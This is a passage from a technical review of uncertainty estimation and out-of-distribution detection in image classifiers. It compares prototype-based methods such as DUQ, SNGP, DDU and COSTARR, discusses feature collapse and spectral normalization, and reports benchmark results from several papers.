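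The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L = -\sum_c \left[\, y_c \log K_c + (1 - y_c)\log(1 - K_c) \,\right]$$

Here $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. The loss is the binary cross-entropy summed over the classes. A cat photo with similarities of 0.9 to the cat prototype and 0.1 to the dog prototype has a loss of 0.21. If its similarity to the dog prototype rises to 0.5, the loss rises to 0.80. The similarities do not have to sum to one, so an input can score near zero for every class.

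Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts the network and the matrices but not the prototypes. Instead, DUQ keeps a running count $n_c$ and a running sum $m_c$ for each class and updates them after every batch of training pictures:

$$n_c \leftarrow \gamma n_c + (1-\gamma)\,n_c^{\text{batch}}, \qquad m_c \leftarrow \gamma m_c + (1-\gamma)\sum_{i} W_c f(x_i), \qquad e_c = \frac{m_c}{n_c}$$

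The sum runs over the pictures of class $c$ in the batch, and $\gamma$ is usually between 0.99 and 0.999. If each batch has the same number of cats and $\gamma$ is 0.999, the new cat prototype is 99.9% the old one and 0.1% the average of the cats in the latest batch. This slow movement keeps training stable. The loss tends to push the prototypes further out with every batch, so van Amersfoort and colleagues penalize large network weights to hold the prototypes in place.

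Nothing so far prevents collapse. For that, DUQ adds a two-sided gradient penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left[\,\Big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \Big\rVert^2 - 1\right]^2$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \sum_c K_c$ measures how fast the total similarity changes as the pixels change, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the squared length of the gradient is 1 and grows as that value moves away from 1. A one-sided version, $\lambda \max(0, \lVert \nabla_x \sum_c K_c \rVert^2 - 1)$, penalizes the gradient only when its squared length exceeds 1.

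| Squared length of the gradient | Two-sided penalty | One-sided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (total similarity does not respond to small changes) | λ | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | λ | λ |

The first row shows why a one-sided penalty fails. A network that maps every picture to the same embedding has collapsed completely, but its gradient is zero everywhere, so the one-sided penalty is zero, while the two-sided penalty is $\lambda$. The two-sided penalty also discourages the network from placing a training picture exactly on its prototype, because the kernel is flat at its peak and the gradient there is zero.

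Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of the penalty speculative. The penalty makes the total similarity respond to changes in the direction of its gradient, but the similarity can stay constant in every direction at right angles to that one. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so there are 3,071 such directions. In the toy case, if the total similarity changes at a rate of 1 with $x_1$ and not at all with $x_2$, the penalty is zero and (1, 1000) still looks familiar. Collapse therefore remains mathematically possible, and the evidence for the penalty is experimental.

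They also tried applying the penalty directly to the embedding, which seems more natural. Calculating it exactly took too much computation, and the approximation they used was too noisy to work on larger datasets. Another alternative was a reversible network, whose input can always be recovered from its output, so no two inputs share an embedding. It worked well on a two-dimensional toy problem, but on images they could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty estimates from it. They conclude that discarding some information is an important reason these classifiers work.

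### What the penalty did in tests

The toy problem, two moons, is two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. DUQ was certain only near the crescents when trained with the two-sided penalty, but with the one-sided penalty or none, regions of high certainty extended far beyond the data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compare the two versions of the penalty only in this test.

They then trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, as the OOD inputs.

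| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| DUQ with the penalty (λ = 0.5) | 93.2% | 0.927 |
| DUQ without the penalty | 94.2% | 0.861 |
| Ordinary softmax network | 94.1% | 0.906 |

Without the penalty, distance to the prototypes detected the house numbers less well than an ordinary softmax network did. The conditional view predicts this, since measuring distance in a network's feature space is no improvement if the network discards the differences that matter. Adding the penalty raised the AUROC by 0.066, about twice the variation between repeated runs of the unpenalized model. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the penalty matters so much here because pictures within a CIFAR-10 class vary widely, which makes the network more likely to collapse them.

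However, the gain over the softmax network was only 0.021, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A deep ensemble, which here averaged the predictions of five separately trained softmax networks, had a slightly higher AUROC of 0.933. The penalty also increased the time DUQ took for one pass through the training data from 27 seconds to 103, close to the 105 seconds for all five networks in the ensemble, but the trained DUQ model ran about four times faster than the ensemble.

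The results were different for FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, with the handwritten digits of MNIST as the OOD inputs. DUQ reached an AUROC of 0.955, far above the 0.843 of a softmax network with the same design and the 0.861 of an ensemble of five such networks. But DUQ scored 0.948 without any penalty, and the difference between the two DUQ scores is within the variation between runs. The best result came from a light penalty, with $\lambda$ at 0.05. At 0.5, the weight used for CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell to 0.932, lower than with no penalty.

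Distance was therefore informative on clothing and digits even though nothing had been done to preserve it. This is consistent with the condition, since a network trained without a penalty can still happen to keep the two datasets apart. It also means that the risk of collapse varies with the data, and that a penalty tuned for one dataset can harm results on another.

### Bi-Lipschitz networks and spectral normalization

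Later researchers state the condition as a pair of limits on how much a network may shrink or stretch distances. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, define a function $f$ as bi-Lipschitz if there are constants $0 < L_1 \le L_2$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

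The upper limit alone makes a function Lipschitz. It ensures smoothness, so a slight change to a picture cannot send its embedding across the feature space. The lower limit prevents collapse by requiring inputs that are far apart to have embeddings at least some distance apart. The toy network that keeps only $x_1$ violates the lower limit because it maps (1, 0) and (1, 1000), which are 1,000 apart, to the same point.

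Most image classifiers cannot meet the lower limit for all possible inputs, because no continuous function can map 3,072 numbers to 512 without sending some different inputs to the same point. A practical classifier can at best be approximately bi-Lipschitz over the kinds of picture it is likely to receive. The formula also usually measures the distance between inputs by their pixel values, which is a poor guide to meaning. A photo of a cat shifted by a few pixels can be further from the original than a slightly blurred copy.

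The most common way to encourage both limits is spectral normalization. Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, and the matrix's spectral norm is the most that it can stretch any vector. Spectral normalization scales the matrix down until this number is below a chosen cap. By itself, that only limits stretching. The lower limit comes from residual connections, a standard feature of many image networks, which add a layer's input back to its output. The layer then computes $x + g(x)$. If $g$ is Lipschitz with a constant $L$ below 1, then

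$$\lVert x + g(x) - x' - g(x') \rVert \;\ge\; \lVert x - x' \rVert - \lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \;\ge\; (1 - L)\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

With $L = 0.5$, the layer keeps at least half of the distance between any two inputs, because the connection carries both inputs forward and $g$ can cancel at most half of the difference between them. It can also add at most half, so the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1.5.

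These guarantees weaken quickly as layers accumulate. Ten such layers could shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original size or stretch it 58 times. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi showed how loose this kind of control is by training a network with spectral normalization to reproduce the line $y = 50x$. The line needs a Lipschitz constant of exactly 50, but the network succeeded only when they raised the cap to about 100.

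### SNGP and DDU

In 2020, Liu and colleagues combined spectral normalization with a different output layer in the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which stores no class prototypes. Its last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on similarity to the training examples and becomes less certain further away from them. For each class, the layer produces a score and a variance that measures the score's uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain that SNGP by default uses the variance to rescale the scores before applying softmax. For example, softmax turns a picture's scores of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" into 98% and 2%. If the picture's embedding is far from the training data and the high variance shrinks the scores to 1 and 0, the probabilities become 73%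 and 27%.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. After training, it makes one pass through the training data to compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of each class's embeddings. It then scores a new embedding $z$ by its density:

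$$q(z) = \sum_c \pi_c \, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density, which is high near a class mean and falls with the Mahalanobis distance from it. Unlike the detector of Lee and colleagues, DDU gives each class its own covariance matrix, so it can represent classes that differ in spread. A low density means that the input is unfamiliar and its softmax probabilities are untrustworthy. The softmax layer still chooses the label without using the densities, so DDU uses the class means only to check the prediction.

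Lee and colleagues had placed no constraint on the feature space. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that this may be why the earlier detector needed extra help to be competitive, including small alterations to each input, a combination of scores from several layers, and tuning on OOD examples. DDU uses none of these. Averaged over 25 runs, networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave the following AUROCs:

| Method | Against SVHN | Against CIFAR-100 | Against Tiny ImageNet |
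|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax network | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU matched or beat the other single networks on all three tests and did about as well as the ensemble. DUQ, despite its gradient penalty, did worse than the ordinary softmax network on all three.

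In a separate experiment that tests collapse more directly, Mukhoti and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits, including deliberately ambiguous ones, and fitted the same kind of density to each network's embeddings. They then tested the networks on pictures of clothing. The densities of the clothes and the digits did not overlap in a network with residual connections and spectral normalization. They overlapped in LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs with neither feature. Because the scoring method was the same for every network, its failure in the older designs must come from their feature spaces.

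This supports the general condition more than spectral normalization in particular, because the networks differ in several ways at once. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual network is already sensitive to changes in its input without spectral normalization, and that this may explain some of the good performance.

### The reply that the methods are fragile

Requiring networks to preserve distance is of limited use if they cannot reliably do so, and DUQ has proved hard to train on tasks with many classes. When Mukhoti and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, training did not converge, so they left it out of that comparison. The loss may be partly responsible, because with 100 classes each picture supplies one term that rewards similarity to its own class's prototype and 99 that reward dissimilarity to the others.

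*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) found similar trouble on a much smaller task. The benchmark tested uncertainty methods on active learning, in which a model selects the examples to be labeled next. On a dataset of 26 capital letters, each described by a short list of measurements, an ordinary network averaged 93% accuracy even when the examples were picked at random. DUQ averaged 20% and SNGP less than 30%, while DDU reached at least 94%. DUQ did well on CIFAR-10 in the same benchmark, coming fairly close to the ensembles. Hofman and colleagues kept DUQ's length scale and penalty weight at the values that suit CIFAR-10. Better tuning might have improved its accuracy on the letters, but the critics call these methods fragile because they need careful tuning on each new dataset.

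Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) criticize this whole family of methods in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*. They argue that some are hard to train and can perform much worse without proper tuning. Many also assume that the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, which may be wrong, especially when labeled examples are scarce. A covariance matrix computed from few examples can also be unstable. On the two moons dataset, DDU gave sensible scores with 2,000 training points, but with 200 its scores became rough and missed the unreliable zone between the crescents. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DDU, which uses its softmax layer to capture ambiguity between classes, but the roughness is a real problem for a density estimate.

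Their alternative keeps the training embeddings themselves and estimates the label probabilities and the density from an input's nearest neighbors. It assumes nothing about the shape of a class. However, it relies on the network's embeddings, so it cannot separate inputs that the network has mapped to the same embedding.

Kinoshita and Toyoizumi object that existing methods do not guarantee that a network is bi-Lipschitz, as they are supposed to. A penalty such as DUQ's only encourages this property. Spectral normalization constrains the network less tightly than it appears to, and in practice the cap is often too high for the proof to apply. Hofman and colleagues, for example, ran SNGP with a cap of 6, but the lower limit of $1 - L$ rules out collapse only when $L$ is below 1.

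Their solution is a network that is bi-Lipschitz by construction. It computes the slope of a bowl-shaped function. The more sharply the bowl curves, the faster its slope changes, so fixing the least and greatest curvature limits how little and how much the output can change for a given change in input. Two settings, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, control these limits for the whole network, with $L_1 = \alpha$ and $L_2 = \alpha + \beta$.

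On the two moons dataset, DUQ with this network was certain in a tighter area around the data than the original DUQ was. On FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.862 to 0.896, and against NotMNIST, a set of letters in varied fonts, from 0.900 to 0.964. Accuracy also rose, from 88.9% to 89.9%.

The FashionMNIST result is weaker evidence about collapse than it first appears. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi set $\alpha$ to 0 and $\beta$ to 3 for that test, so the network could not stretch distances more than threefold but could shrink them to zero. The improvement must therefore come from something other than a guaranteed lower limit on distances, perhaps the smoothness or the new architecture. Their version of the original DUQ also scored well below the AUROC of 0.955 that van Amersfoort and colleagues reported on the same pair of datasets.

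Even a method that separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs may give misleading numbers. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested the calibration of methods of this kind as the inputs drifted gradually away from the training data. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence.

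The methods detected out-of-distribution inputs well, and Postels and colleagues extended them to semantic segmentation, the task of labeling every pixel in an image. But the methods were poorly calibrated under gradual shift, which they consider serious enough to undermine the methods' practical use. A method that detects unusual inputs well can still be poorly calibrated. For example, it can correctly rank a foggy street as stranger than a clear one but give no usable estimate of how many more mistakes to expect in the fog.

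### How the methods stood in 2026

Two assessments from 2026 disagree. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DDU and the related method DUE "high" for OOD detection, the same as deep ensembles. They place SNGP between medium and high and call it one of the strongest single-model methods. They also list drawbacks, including sensitivity to how training constrains the features, and broaden the warning from Postels and colleagues about calibration, saying that the reliability of these methods depends on the choice of architecture and training.

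The survey gives all three methods a single high rating and cites the DDU paper for it. In that paper's CIFAR-10 tests, DUQ scored below an ordinary softmax network. The survey's scale defines "low" as near or below the softmax baseline, so on this evidence DUQ should not share DDU's high rating.

Hofman and colleagues ran the methods themselves, alongside about 20 others. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD test and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the far-OOD tests. For ImageNet, the near-OOD sets contained objects outside its 1,000 classes, and the far-OOD sets contained textures and photographs of plants and animals. They reported DUQ results only for CIFAR-10.

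| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

DUQ and SNGP did worse than an ordinary network in every test that included them. DDU roughly equaled an ensemble of ten networks on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was slightly better than the ordinary network at detecting far-OOD inputs but much worse at detecting near-OOD ones, with an AUROC of 0.681 against the ordinary network's 0.777.

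The ImageNet results do not settle whether preserving distance would help at that scale. Hofman and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way and trained it for another 20 passes through the data. If the original training had erased some of the differences between ImageNet's classes and similar objects outside them, a constraint added afterwards may have come too late to restore them.

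## The view that a classifier's features cannot show where an input came from

Researchers who want networks to preserve distance treat feature collapse as a defect that better training can fix. Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental, because training only on known classes does not teach a classifier what separates them from everything else. Distance in its feature space shows whether an input's features are unusual, but not whether the input comes from a different distribution. In the earlier pet example, the half-hidden dog scored only 0.35 even though it was in-distribution, and the wolf scored 0.86 even though it was OOD.

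Li and colleagues attribute most of the errors of feature-based detectors to two failures. In the first, familiar and unfamiliar inputs have indistinguishable features. In the second, their features differ in only a few directions, and many irrelevant directions obscure the difference.

### Indistinguishable features

To demonstrate the first failure, Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of its test pictures correctly. They then gave it pictures of dogs and tried to detect them by their Mahalanobis distance from the three classes. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. When they plotted the embeddings along their two main directions of variation, the dog embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cat embeddings.

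This is unsurprising given the training task. Fur and four legs are probably enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, and dogs have both. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the general pattern of classifiers confidently mistaking new categories for known ones they closely resemble. But how similar two categories look to people is only a rough guide to whether a classifier will confuse them. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) points out that detection depends on the cues the classifier uses, so an OOD set close in meaning to the training data can still be easy to detect if it differs in those cues.

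How much information about origin do the features contain, then? A feature-based detector works only from the embedding $z$, so its score is some function of $z$. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the densities of in-distribution and OOD embeddings. The best possible score is the ratio

$$r(z) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(z)}{p_{\text{in}}(z)},$$

which is high where OOD inputs are relatively common. No other function of $z$ can have a higher AUROC. If the two densities are the same everywhere, the ratio is always 1 and no distance measure can do better than chance.

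Computing this ratio requires OOD data, which a real detector doesn't have in advance. Li and colleagues used such data to estimate the limit. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet (two ResNets and two vision transformers), they trained a linear classifier, which they call the oracle, to separate the embeddings of ImageNet pictures from those of OOD ones. They tested the oracle on held-out embeddings and counted one minus its AUROC as irreducible error, since a detector without OOD examples should do no better. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet.

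The true irreducible error could be lower than the oracle's, because the oracle is linear and the best detector may not be. Suppose an embedding is a single number, with cats near −2, trucks near 2 and dogs near 0. A linear classifier can only rank the inputs from low to high, so its AUROC is 0.5, but distance to the nearest class average picks out every dog. A linear classifier can separate inputs in far more ways when the embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the oracle is probably a fair estimate there. Li and colleagues call it a proxy for the best feature-based method.

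Larger models reduce the error slowly. Li and colleagues repeated the test on twelve models, the largest being the ViT-G/14 version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. They compared ImageNet with ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The oracle still misordered more than 5% of pairs, which limits detection but does not cripple it. For every model, the best of six existing detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the shortfall came from irrelevant features.

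### Irrelevant features

A detector can miss a difference that its features contain. Suppose each embedding has 1,000 uncorrelated entries, and ordinary inputs vary around their class average with a variance of 1 in each entry. OOD inputs are shifted by three standard deviations in one entry and look normal in the rest. Squared distance along that one entry gives an AUROC of 0.97. Over all 1,000 entries, the squared distance of ordinary inputs averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds only 9 to that average, so the AUROC drops to 0.56.

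Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the OOD data to choose the features. They found the directions in which the combined ImageNet and OOD embeddings varied most (their principal components), kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, and used whichever number gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average and, for the vision transformers, closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

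But the directions that help detect one OOD set can hurt detection of another. For one vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection of textures and of iNaturalist's plants and animals considerably worse. In the made-up case, a detector that kept only the shifted entry would miss every OOD input that differed only in other entries. Choosing which entries to keep therefore requires knowing what kind of OOD input will arrive. Two existing methods, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to discount irrelevant features using only training data. They improved detection for the ResNets, but for the transformers they did about as well as the plain Mahalanobis distance or slightly worse.

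Describing the training data more accurately doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues took the Mahalanobis detector for a ResNet-50 and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. As they did this, the model fitted the ImageNet embeddings less and less well, but its AUROC against ImageNet-OOD rose steadily.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in other kinds of data. The paper measures how a network's embedding of an input changes when parts of the network are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on these measurements with OOD labels identified the input's origin with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector without labels matched it. In the hardest case, newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors without labels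 scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

Balachandran also shows that a detector can appear to fail badly because the test is faulty. On a set of scanned documents, one detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, because the test treated memos as an unfamiliar class even though they had been in the training data. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the same detector scored 0.911 and plain Mahalanobis distance scored 0.937. Li and colleagues' dog experiment does not have this flaw, since their network never trained on dogs.

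### Whether the limit can be lifted

One fix is to add a class for "anything else" and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues tried this with a network trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Another fix, outlier exposure, trains the network to give uncertain predictions for a large set of unrelated pictures. It improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.

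Changing what the features encode seems more promising. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) studies classifiers trained on a single domain and uses a second network, the teacher, to guide their training. For a classifier of bird species, a car would be outside the domain, while a bird of a species not among its classes would be within it. With a ResNet-50, the teacher's guidance lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 for inputs outside the domain from 25.6% to 13.9%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The paper still calls detection within the domain largely unsolved. The teacher's own features gave an FPR95 of 81.2% there, compared with 1.1% outside the domain.

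Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no detector, whatever its features, can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Someone has to decide which differences count, as with the second feature in van Amersfoort and colleagues' toy case.

However, detection by distance provably works under a suitable assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that it isn't enough for in-distribution and OOD inputs never to coincide, because any finite training set is compatible with infinitely many borders between them. They then assume that every OOD input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible in-distribution input. In that case, a detector that accepts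 only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer in-distribution inputs as the training set grows.

This rule, which is close to the nearest-neighbor detector of Sun and colleagues, shows that distance can reveal where an input came from when the two kinds of input are well separated in the space where the detector measures it. Li and colleagues' argument applies when the two kinds are not well separated, as with the dogs and cats in their experiment.

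### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that detectors based on classifiers flag an unfamiliar object because familiar features are missing, not because they register anything new. A class's logit, its score before softmax, is a weighted sum of features, many of which respond to patterns the network learned in training. An unfamiliar object contains fewer of these patterns, so fewer features respond, the highest logit is lower, and the detector flags the object.

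In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a picture from a known class strongly activated about ten features on average, while a picture from a new class activated about six. Dietterich and Guyer then trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, birds and trains, and blurred the object in each picture to see which features depended on it. They used these features to analyze why pictures of other things, such as cats and sofas, had low logits. In the picture that looked most novel, weaker responses from features that normally support the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, while all other object-related features together lowered it by 1.3. Across 857 pictures, the features that normally support the predicted class accounted for nearly all of the variation in the novelty score.

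The hypothesis predicts that hiding part of a familiar object will cause false alarms. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects and left the new ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The hypothesis also predicts that detection will improve if the network learns more features. Adding 80 classes to a ten-class network's training raised the AUROC of the highest logit from 0.757 to 0.886. The Mahalanobis detector reached only 0.588 even with the extra classes. Dietterich and Guyer attribute this to the detector weighting the features the same way for every class, whereas a logit depends only on the features relevant to its own class. Their explanation fits Li and colleagues' account of irrelevant features.

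If detectors respond only to the absence of familiar features, they can miss an unfamiliar object that appears beside a familiar one. Dietterich and Guyer argue this without testing it, but PIP-Net's scoring shows how it could happen. In the small version described earlier, a cat photo scored 6.0 for "cat". Adding a fox beside the cat keeps the score at 6.0 or higher, provided the cat's own matches don't change, because PIP-Net uses each prototype's best match anywhere in the picture and has no negative weights. Measuring distance to class averages might work better, since the fox could move the whole embedding away from the cat average, but only if some features respond to foxes. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each one.

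Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for novel content in the input itself. They use a type of network whose computation for a given picture can be written as a single linear map, showing which parts of the picture the network used. The less this map aligns with the picture, the more of the picture remains unexplained, and they add this unexplained amount to an ordinary distance score. On difficult benchmarks, the combination reduced missed anomalies by up to 40%. Unlike a prototype score, their method can therefore detect evidence that never reached the final embedding.

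### COSTARR and the features a class ignores

Some evidence of novelty does reach the embedding, but the classifier's last layer discards it. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *COSTARR*, call this the attenuation hypothesis. For each class, the last layer puts small weights on features that matter mainly to other classes. This helps to classify known inputs but also hides unusual values of those features.

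Their score uses the features both before and after weighting. With $F$ for the embedding, $W_m$ for the weights of the predicted class $m$ and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, it is

$$S(x) = \lambda_m \cdot \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \cos\big([F,\; F \odot W_m],\; \hat\mu_m\big)\Big)$$

Here $\lambda_m$ is the highest logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the square brackets join the two lists into one. $\hat\mu_m$ is the average of the joined list over correctly classified training pictures of the class, so it is a prototype.

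Suppose the embedding has one entry for whiskers and one for propellers, and "cat" gives them weights of 2 and 0. A typical cat has the embedding (3, 0), and a strange object with both whiskers and a propeller has (3, 4). Both have a logit of 6. The typical cat's joined list is (3, 0, 6, 0), which matches the prototype exactly, so its similarity term is 1. The strange object's list is (3, 4, 6, 0), which gives a similarity term of 0.93, so COSTARR can distinguish it from the cat despite their equal logits.

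Rabinowitz and colleagues compared 40 pictures of one ImageNet class with the unknown pictures that the network most confidently assigned to that class. The average logits were close, at 8.96 for the pictures of the class and 8.14 for the unknown pictures, but the average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

They tested the method on five networks trained to recognize ImageNet's classes. The table gives overall accuracy at a threshold chosen beforehand on other known and unknown pictures. The unknown test inputs come from NINCO, a set of pictures checked to contain no ImageNet objects. PostMax, the strongest earlier method, divides the highest logit by the length of the embedding.

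| Network | Highest softmax probability | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.693 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.707 | 0.714 | 0.744 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.734 | 0.755 | 0.756 |
| ViT-H | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Hiera-H | 0.744 | 0.758 | 0.788 |

COSTARR performed best on every network and with three other sets of unknown pictures, although its lead on ConvNeXtV2-H was tiny. It is less clear that the recovered features explain its lead. On a related measure, PostMax scored 0.784 on Hiera-H and COSTARR scored 0.812. A version of COSTARR with only the weighted features, which should lack the discarded information, scored 0.807, and a version with only the unweighted features scored 0.809. Most of the gain on that network seems to come from comparing the input with a class average, whichever features are used.

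COSTARR is also limited to the features in the embedding. It can use a propeller feature that doesn't count toward "cat", but only if the network has such a feature. The method therefore addresses part of the problem of irrelevant features, but it doesn't help when the features of different inputs are indistinguishable.

### The reply that a prototype model judges only its own answer

Defenders of prototype models can accept nearly all of this and make a smaller claim, that an input's failure to match any prototype shows a lack of support for the predicted label, wherever the input came from. The earlier argument for abstaining concerned support for the label and did not depend on the input's origin. Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret their score in a similar way, as an estimate of the probability that an input belongs to a known class and has the right label. If the score is low because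 the network has misclassified a familiar input, they regard the rejection as a possible benefit. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) likewise argues for evaluating together how well a classifier detects OOD inputs and how well it anticipates its own errors.

The reply works well for covariate shift. If a classifier places a blurry picture of a dog close to the dog prototype and labels it "dog", it fails to detect the change of distribution, but its label is correct and the similarity supports it. Li and colleagues would not object, since they say many applications need models that cope with noisy pictures or a new hospital's scanner rather than flag them. They make the same complaint about methods based on epistemic uncertainty, which they say measure doubt about the label rather than about the input's origin. Anyone who uses a model only to judge the reliability of its label already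 accepts this limitation.

Irrelevant features are still partly a problem. Suppose odd lighting in an ordinary cat photo moves its embedding in a direction in which the class averages do not differ. The shift adds the same amount to the squared Euclidean distance from every prototype, so the label stays the same. But the maximum similarity falls, and the model marks a correct answer as poorly supported. Measuring similarity only in the directions that separate the classes would prevent this false alarm, but it would also ignore any novelty in the other directions. The smaller claim, that low similarity signals an unreliable prediction, doesn't remove this trade-off, but it lets people test it by checking how often low-scoring answers are wrong.

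Indistinguishable features are as serious a problem for using low similarity to flag unreliable predictions as for using it to show where an input came from. A prototype model built on the features from Li and colleagues' experiment would classify most of the dogs as cats, and their close match to the cat prototypes would wrongly indicate that the predictions were well supported.

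## Which kind of uncertainty low similarity measures

A prediction can be unreliable because the training data contained nothing like the input, or because the input fits two classes about equally well. Labeling more pictures of the unfamiliar kind might fix the first problem, but it wouldn't help with a scrawled digit that could be a 3 or an 8. In the usual interpretation, which van Amersfoort and colleagues give informally, an input far from every prototype has high epistemic uncertainty and an input close to two prototypes has high aleatoric uncertainty.

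That reading fits the airplane and the scrawled digit, but an input's position does not always show why the prediction is uncertain. A photo too blurred for anyone to name the animal may land far from every prototype, and training on additional sharp photos would not make it any clearer. Two bird species may have nearly identical prototypes only because the network has seen too few of either to learn what distinguishes them. An input between those prototypes has epistemic uncertainty, even though it is close to both.

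### Distance rejection and ambiguity rejection

Pattern recognition researchers distinguished ambiguous inputs from inputs far from the training data decades ago. Chow's classical rule rejects an input when its highest class probability falls below a threshold. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, credit Dubuisson and Masson with adding a second rule in 1993, which rejects an input when the training data around it are too sparse. Dubuisson and Masson called this distance rejection and contrasted it with Chow's ambiguity rejection. *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification* (2015) applies the distinction to prototype classifiers. It counts an input as ambiguous if it lies near a decision boundary or where classes overlap, and mentions the smallest distance to a prototype as a score for outliers.

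Le Capitaine and Frélicot point out that similarities which need not sum to one make the two cases easier to tell apart. One of their examples is

$$u_i(x) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + d^2(x, v_i)},$$

where $v_i$ is the prototype of class $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how fast the similarity falls. The largest $u_i$ can then serve as the test for distance rejection, and the ratio of the second largest to the largest as the test for ambiguity. With $\alpha = 5$ and the two-number embeddings from the pet classifier, the scores are:

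| Input | Similarity to cat | Similarity to dog | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photo at (4, 2) | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Picture halfway between the prototypes | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Airplane at (8, 7) | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.91 |

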